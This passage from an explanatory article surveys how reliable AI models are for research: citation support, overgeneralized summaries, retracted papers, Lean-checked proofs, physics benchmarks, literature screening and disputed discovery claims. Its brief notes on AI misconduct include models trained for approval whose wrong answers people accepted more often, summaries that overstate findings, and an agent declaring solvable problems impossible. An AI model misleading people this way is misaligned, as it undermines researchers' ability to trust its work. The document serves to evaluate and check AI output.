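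The paper appeared in February 2026, four months before Claude Fable 5, so it can't settle the conflicting secondhand claims about whether Fable 5 does better or worse on the benchmark. None of these audits compares a model with and without safety training. They tested finished products, whose results depend on the search tool and the writing process at least as much as on the model's training.

### Medical and news answers

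Medicine was one of the first subjects where researchers measured citation support at scale. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a tool that generates medical questions, splits each answer into statements and has a model check them against the cited pages. In an early version, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on these checks 88% of the time.

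Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. The figures for whole answers are higher partly because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If every statement had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 14 statements would pass only 49% of the time. Comparing two studies therefore requires first checking whether each counts statements or whole answers.

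The largest study on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy errors such as invented details or outdated information. Since these two figures add up to 51%, at least 6% of the answers had both kinds of problem. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing.

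Much stronger assistants have since replaced these, and the EBU already found some improvement over an earlier BBC study. The journalists' grades also depend on editorial judgment, so the 45% is not comparable with the rates from SourceCheckup or HalluHard. More recent work suggests the errors are becoming subtler. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgment, which can lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

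### Summaries that claim too much

An assistant can also find the right paper and cite it correctly but still exaggerate its findings. For example, it might read a trial that followed patients for one year and write that the benefit lasts for life.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader than the evidence. A typical change is from "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective", which drops the limits on who was treated and when. Another turns a finding into a recommendation that the researchers didn't make.

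Most of the models overgeneralized, and three of them (DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and Claude models did best. In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models as for human writers. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of human summaries had the fault, the odds would be 0.25. The models' odds would then be about 1.21, which means 55% of their summaries would have the fault, less than three times the human rate.

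The models were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize when the prompt told them to avoid inaccuracies as when it simply asked for a summary. The study doesn't establish why. Peters has suggested that models learn the general tendency to overgeneralize from science writing, where exaggeration is common, and that users' preference for answers that sound helpful and widely applicable strengthens it. If so, training for approval contributes to the problem, but nobody has tested this by comparing training stages.

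Peters and Chin-Yee recommend asking for summaries in the past tense, which ties each result to the study that produced it. When a summary makes a claim in the present tense, a reader can check whom the researchers studied. The models in the experiment are well over a year old, and the trend from older to newer models may not have continued.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously wrong, but the text usually stays online. A model may have learned a paper's claims before the retraction, and a search tool may open a copy without a retraction notice on a university website.

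*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. The researchers asked it to assess the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got fairly high scores. The researchers then extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers affirmed the claim.

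That was a small model without search, so it was unlikely to have information about recent retractions. Search tools for scholars are better able to find retractions, but they can also fail to mention them. In September 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported a test with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions.

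This failure is easier to fix than most. Crossref, the organization that registers most scholarly DOIs, gives free access to a large database of retractions, and an ordinary program can look up every reference before the answer appears. Consensus added retraction data after the test, and when the magazine tried again, Consensus cited only five of the papers. Those five show that such databases have gaps. A citation to a sound paper that relied on a retracted one would also still pass the check.

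### Systems built for scholarship

Specialized tools can avoid many of these problems by limiting the model's sources and checking its output. The best-documented example is OpenScholar, an open system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that searches 45 million open-access papers instead of the whole web. It retrieves relevant passages, drafts an answer with citations and lists the draft's weaknesses, such as a section that needs more experimental results. It then searches again to fill the gaps, revises the answer and checks that the cited passages support the statements.

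Asai and colleagues (2024) built OpenScholar and tested it on literature questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. GPT-4o without search invented 78% to 90% of its citations on these questions. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, even though its own model has only 8 billion weights.

Sixteen scientists also compared AI answers to 108 of the questions with answers written by other experts. They preferred the small OpenScholar model's answers to the experts' 51% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answers 32% of the time when it worked alone, and 70% of the time when it worked within the OpenScholar system, which added good retrieval and a checking step.

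The scientists mainly liked the coverage of OpenScholar's answers, which were also longer than the human ones. The human experts spent roughly an hour on each answer, so the study did not compare OpenScholar with a published review that took months. Preferring an answer also doesn't establish that every sentence in it is right. OpenScholar also can't read papers behind a paywall, which in some fields include much of the important work.

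Models do best when the task is narrower still and they are given the right document. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo the same eight questions about each of a series of journal articles on cloud physics. Its answers matched human-checked ones 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the question. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and it did this well because it did not have to find the articles, choose between them or draw an overall conclusion from them.

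## How far to trust a model with each research task

How far a researcher can rely on a model depends on how often it is wrong and how hard its errors are to catch. A computer rejects a faulty step in a formal proof, while years may pass before anyone notices that a "new" result was already in someone's dissertation. The tasks here are ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

### Formal proof

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits Lean with reducing the need for repeated manual checking. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains that recent AI lets mathematicians check their own papers this way, and gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model.

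OpenAI provided a large test case on October 6, 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

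Three in 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found within a day. It also doesn't measure how often the model succeeds. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the company published results on roughly 9% of them. A mathematician who gives such a model one hard open problem should usually expect no result.

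Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and that none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence that the code kept other manuscripts from being withdrawn, because all three failed because of a single error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code.

The code sharply reduces what a person has to check, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because it also allows zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally too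 easy is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees the Lean files could easily assume it did.

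An expert can usually check the statement quickly, but there are some large exceptions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional groups.

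Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory while checking it. Anthropic lent the author a machine that completed the check, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Calculation and code

Calculations have no equivalent of Lean, but a researcher can often compare the answer with an independent one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. Most extend a known method to a new case, and a typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess.

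The researchers tested five agents, each a model with tools for writing and running code. They ran every problem once with web search and once without. The costs in the table are for the runs with search.

| Model | Correct with web search, of 50 | Correct without web search, of 50 | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
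| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list price |

Astra was tested on only 50 problems in one run, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. The gap between Astra and the cheaper models is much too large to be due to chance, so whether AI can do physics calculations depends on the model.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, it was clear that Astra's answers were right. When a model and a person disagree, there is therefore reason to recheck both.

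The real errors suggest what to look for:

- Gemini and GLM copied formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime into a problem with four dimensions.
- Opus took its starting data from a related paper, although the problem specified different data. It didn't make this mistake without web search.
- Without web search, Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

In the first two cases the model started from the wrong inputs, so a physicist who checked only the algebra would miss the error. It helps to compare every formula and starting value with the problem, and then run the method on a simple case with a known answer.

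A right number can also come from an incomplete argument. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded physics derivations against detailed marking schemes. Five models fully solved between 49% and 68% of the problems that asked them to derive a published result. When the researchers changed the theoretical conditions and allowed no outside help, the range was 19% to 74%. Tools helped four of the models finish more of these problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained, so a physicist who intends to publish a derivation should check more than the final number. These results can't be compared directly with those of *TheoPhysEval*, because the two studies used different models and problems.

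In code, the easiest errors to catch are those that stop the program, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, but a program can run normally with errors in its data. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that retrieves gene positions from the wrong genome build (version of the reference DNA sequence). The program would still produce a table, but the biological conclusions could be worthless. An agent can also treat a partial genome as complete or miss records because a database labels them inconsistently. A researcher should therefore check the input files as well as the output.

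### Finding papers

It takes seconds to confirm that a paper exists, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading at least part of it. In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 often cited real papers that didn't support their claims, even with search.

A reader who opens the paper may also find a retraction notice. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The model's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases, and it advised caution in only three.

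Missing papers are harder to detect because there is nothing to open. Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate. Suppose a model finds 40 relevant papers, a librarian finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The model has found 24 of the librarian's 30 papers, or 80%. If it found the same share of all relevant papers, there are about

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are probably missing.

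The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both rely on the same database, they will miss many of the same papers, and the true number missing will be higher than estimated. Running the same model twice is a particularly poor way to do this test.

### Screening and data extraction

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question. Reviewers screen thousands of abstracts for relevance, then copy numbers from the remaining papers into a table. A model can do both jobs quickly, but high accuracy in screening can mean very little.

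Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant. A model keeps 95% of the relevant ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the rest. People then have only $190 + 490 = 680$ abstracts to read, and the model's overall accuracy is 95%. A program that discarded every abstract would be 98% accurate but would find none of the relevant studies. The most important measure is therefore sensitivity, the share of relevant studies the model keeps.

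Reading a sample of the discarded abstracts is a poor way to check whether the model missed relevant ones. In the example, the model discarded 9,320 abstracts, including 10 relevant ones. Someone who read 300 of these at random would have about a 72% chance of finding no relevant abstracts and might conclude that the model had missed nothing.

A better check is to give the model studies already known to be relevant, perhaps from an earlier review, and count how many it keeps. If it keeps all of 60 such studies, its true miss rate is probably below about 5%, by a standard rule that divides 3 by the number of cases. This estimate could still be too optimistic, because well-known studies may be easier to recognize. Reviewers also need to check whether a safety filter passed some abstracts to another model.

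Extraction is easier to check because a reader can look up each number in the paper. Even GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, extracted data well from papers on cloud physics. Suppose a newer model gets 95% of items right and a review needs eight items from each of 100 papers. On average, 40 of the 800 entries will be wrong. If the errors are independent, only about 66% of the papers will have all eight items right.

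Some of those errors matter far more than others. A standard deviation measures how much individual patients differ, and a standard error measures how uncertain their average is. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. If a model enters the standard error in the column for standard deviations, the review software will treat the average as ten times more precise than it is. Reviews usually weight studies by the square of their precision, so the study will get about 100 times the weight it should. Reviewers who can't check every entry should start with the numbers that determine the weights and the main result.

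### Summarising

An error in a summary often takes more work to catch than an error in an extracted number, because the error can be an omission. A reader may have to go through the whole paper to notice that a result held only for one age group. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models tend to drop such limits, even when told to avoid inaccuracies.

A biology claim from September 2026 shows how far a summary can go beyond the evidence. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive presented a system found in viral DNA as a "Claude-led discovery" that might one day lead to another method of gene editing. The system, called ART, combines an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template, a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. In the laboratory, infected bacteria copied the repeats into separate short RNA molecules. This suggests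 the repeats have some function, but nobody knows what it is, and no experiment has shown ART editing a gene.

A summary that called ART "a new gene editor" would therefore go well beyond the evidence. A reader can catch this kind of error by looking in the results section for what the researchers measured, in whom or what, and for how long, then comparing that with the summary.

### Judging novelty

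No literature search can prove that a result is new, though finding one earlier paper can prove that it isn't. In 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution.

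GPT-5 was useful as a search tool, and anyone could confirm this by reading the papers. The mistake was treating one website's list as a complete record of mathematics.

The dispute over ART is harder to settle because it depends on unpublished work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's best-known gene-editing tool, also has regular repeats in its DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of the relevant type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

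Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says this unpublished work had already described the same patterns and that drafts of it were on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) adds that researchers say they had been studying these structures since 2022.

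Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Whether anyone had noticed the pattern before is a separate question from whether Claude found it without much human help. If Mestre's account is right, the pattern was already known, even if Claude found it independently. Outsiders can't yet compare the two sets of work. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude needed little help in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Their records of the agents' work show that Claude noticed the odd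 repeats while looking directly at the DNA. But the researchers had chosen the family of enzymes to search, and four of the six are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out.

No literature search, by a person or a model, could have found Mestre's drafts. A search can at most justify the statement "we found no published report of this". Before claiming more, a researcher should ask specialists who know about unpublished work in the field.

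A new result can be correct but fail to give proper credit. In August 2026, critics accused OpenAI of research misconduct over other mathematical results. OpenAI answered that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). A Lean proof can't settle a dispute over credit, because Lean only checks the logic.

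Judging whether a new question is worth asking may be even harder. Chandra and colleagues noticed that when agents were asked for new physics problems, they focused on details that a person might find uninteresting. The researchers describe this as their own experience, not a measurement.

### The chance of at least one error

Small error rates add up over a long document. If each of 40 references has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

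$$1 - 0.98^{40} = 55\%.$$

Such a list contains 0.8 wrong references on average. The error rate for each reference would have to fall to about 0.13% to bring the chance of any error in the list below 5%.

Errors are not always independent. For example, a model might take five references from one unreliable web page. In the table, the average stays at 0.8 wrong references per list, and only how the errors cluster changes.

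| How errors occur | Chance that the list has any | Average number wrong if it does | Chance that eight checks find one if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 55% | 1.4 | 27% |
| In eight groups of five, each all right or all wrong | 15% | 5.4 | 100%, with one check per group |
| All 40 right or all wrong | 2% | 40 | 100% |

When errors cluster, a reference list is more likely to be error-free, but a list that does have errors will have many more of them. Clustering also makes spot checks more useful if the checker knows how the references are grouped.

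In the *Lancet* audit, most of the published papers with invented references had only one or two. A spot check would miss most of these, so someone has to check every reference.

Errors in mathematics and physics cluster more, because later steps depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's single sign error ruined three manuscripts. In *TheoPhysEval*, GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, which largely explains why it did worse with web search than without. The best place to start checking is the step that most others depend on.

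No check is perfect. If a reader catches 90% of the wrong references, each reference still has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, and the chance that the list contains an error falls from 55% to 7.7%. A second reader with the same catch rate would lower that chance to 0.8% if the two readers' misses were independent, but would leave it at 7.7% if both missed the same errors.

### How well people catch errors

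A catch rate of 90% may be too optimistic. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people accepted 47% of a model's wrong answers before it was trained for approval and 70% afterwards.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and checkers accept 90% of the right ones. If they also accept 70% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer is right only

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 56\%$$

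of the time. The check has barely improved on the 50% they started with. If they accept 47% of the wrong answers, the figure is 66%.

*Verified Misguidance* notes that citations can make even unsupported answers seem credible. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher who worked on the GPT-4o test, warned about people who read the answer and never click through to the retracted paper.

Wen and colleagues' results are good evidence that people can over-trust a fluent answer. They don't show how often this happens with current assistants, because the study used small, older models and put participants under time pressure. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

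People can also distrust a model when it is right, as happened in the first round of marking in *TheoPhysEval*. The researchers discovered this by rechecking the calculations, which is slower than judging whether an answer sounds convincing.

### A checking procedure

Four steps address the most common problems. The evidence for them is uneven, and none of these studies tested all four together.

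1. Open every cited source, find the passage that supports the claim and look for a retraction notice. Researchers have tested part of this step. Rao and colleagues nearly eliminated dead links by giving models a tool to check them. Having a person read the passage is sensible, but the audits of citation support didn't measure how many errors an ordinary reader would catch that way.

2. Ask the question without revealing the hoped-for answer. Several experiments support this step. Sharma and colleagues found that suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy, and Parikh found that wording still changes the answers of models from 2026. These experiments used short questions, so the benefit over a whole research project is unknown.

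3. Record the exact prompt, the date, the model version, the effort setting and any notice that another model answered. This is only sensible. It prevents no errors, but if a fault in one model comes to light later, the researcher can find the affected answers.

4. Get a second check that is as independent as possible. The evidence here is partial. Abstaining whenever two attempts disagreed raised GPT-5's score when Kalai and colleagues penalized errors. But a model can make the same mistake every time, so a different method is better than a repeated question. For a calculation, that could mean a second program written from scratch. For data extraction, it could mean a colleague who gets the paper and the list of items but doesn't see the model's table.
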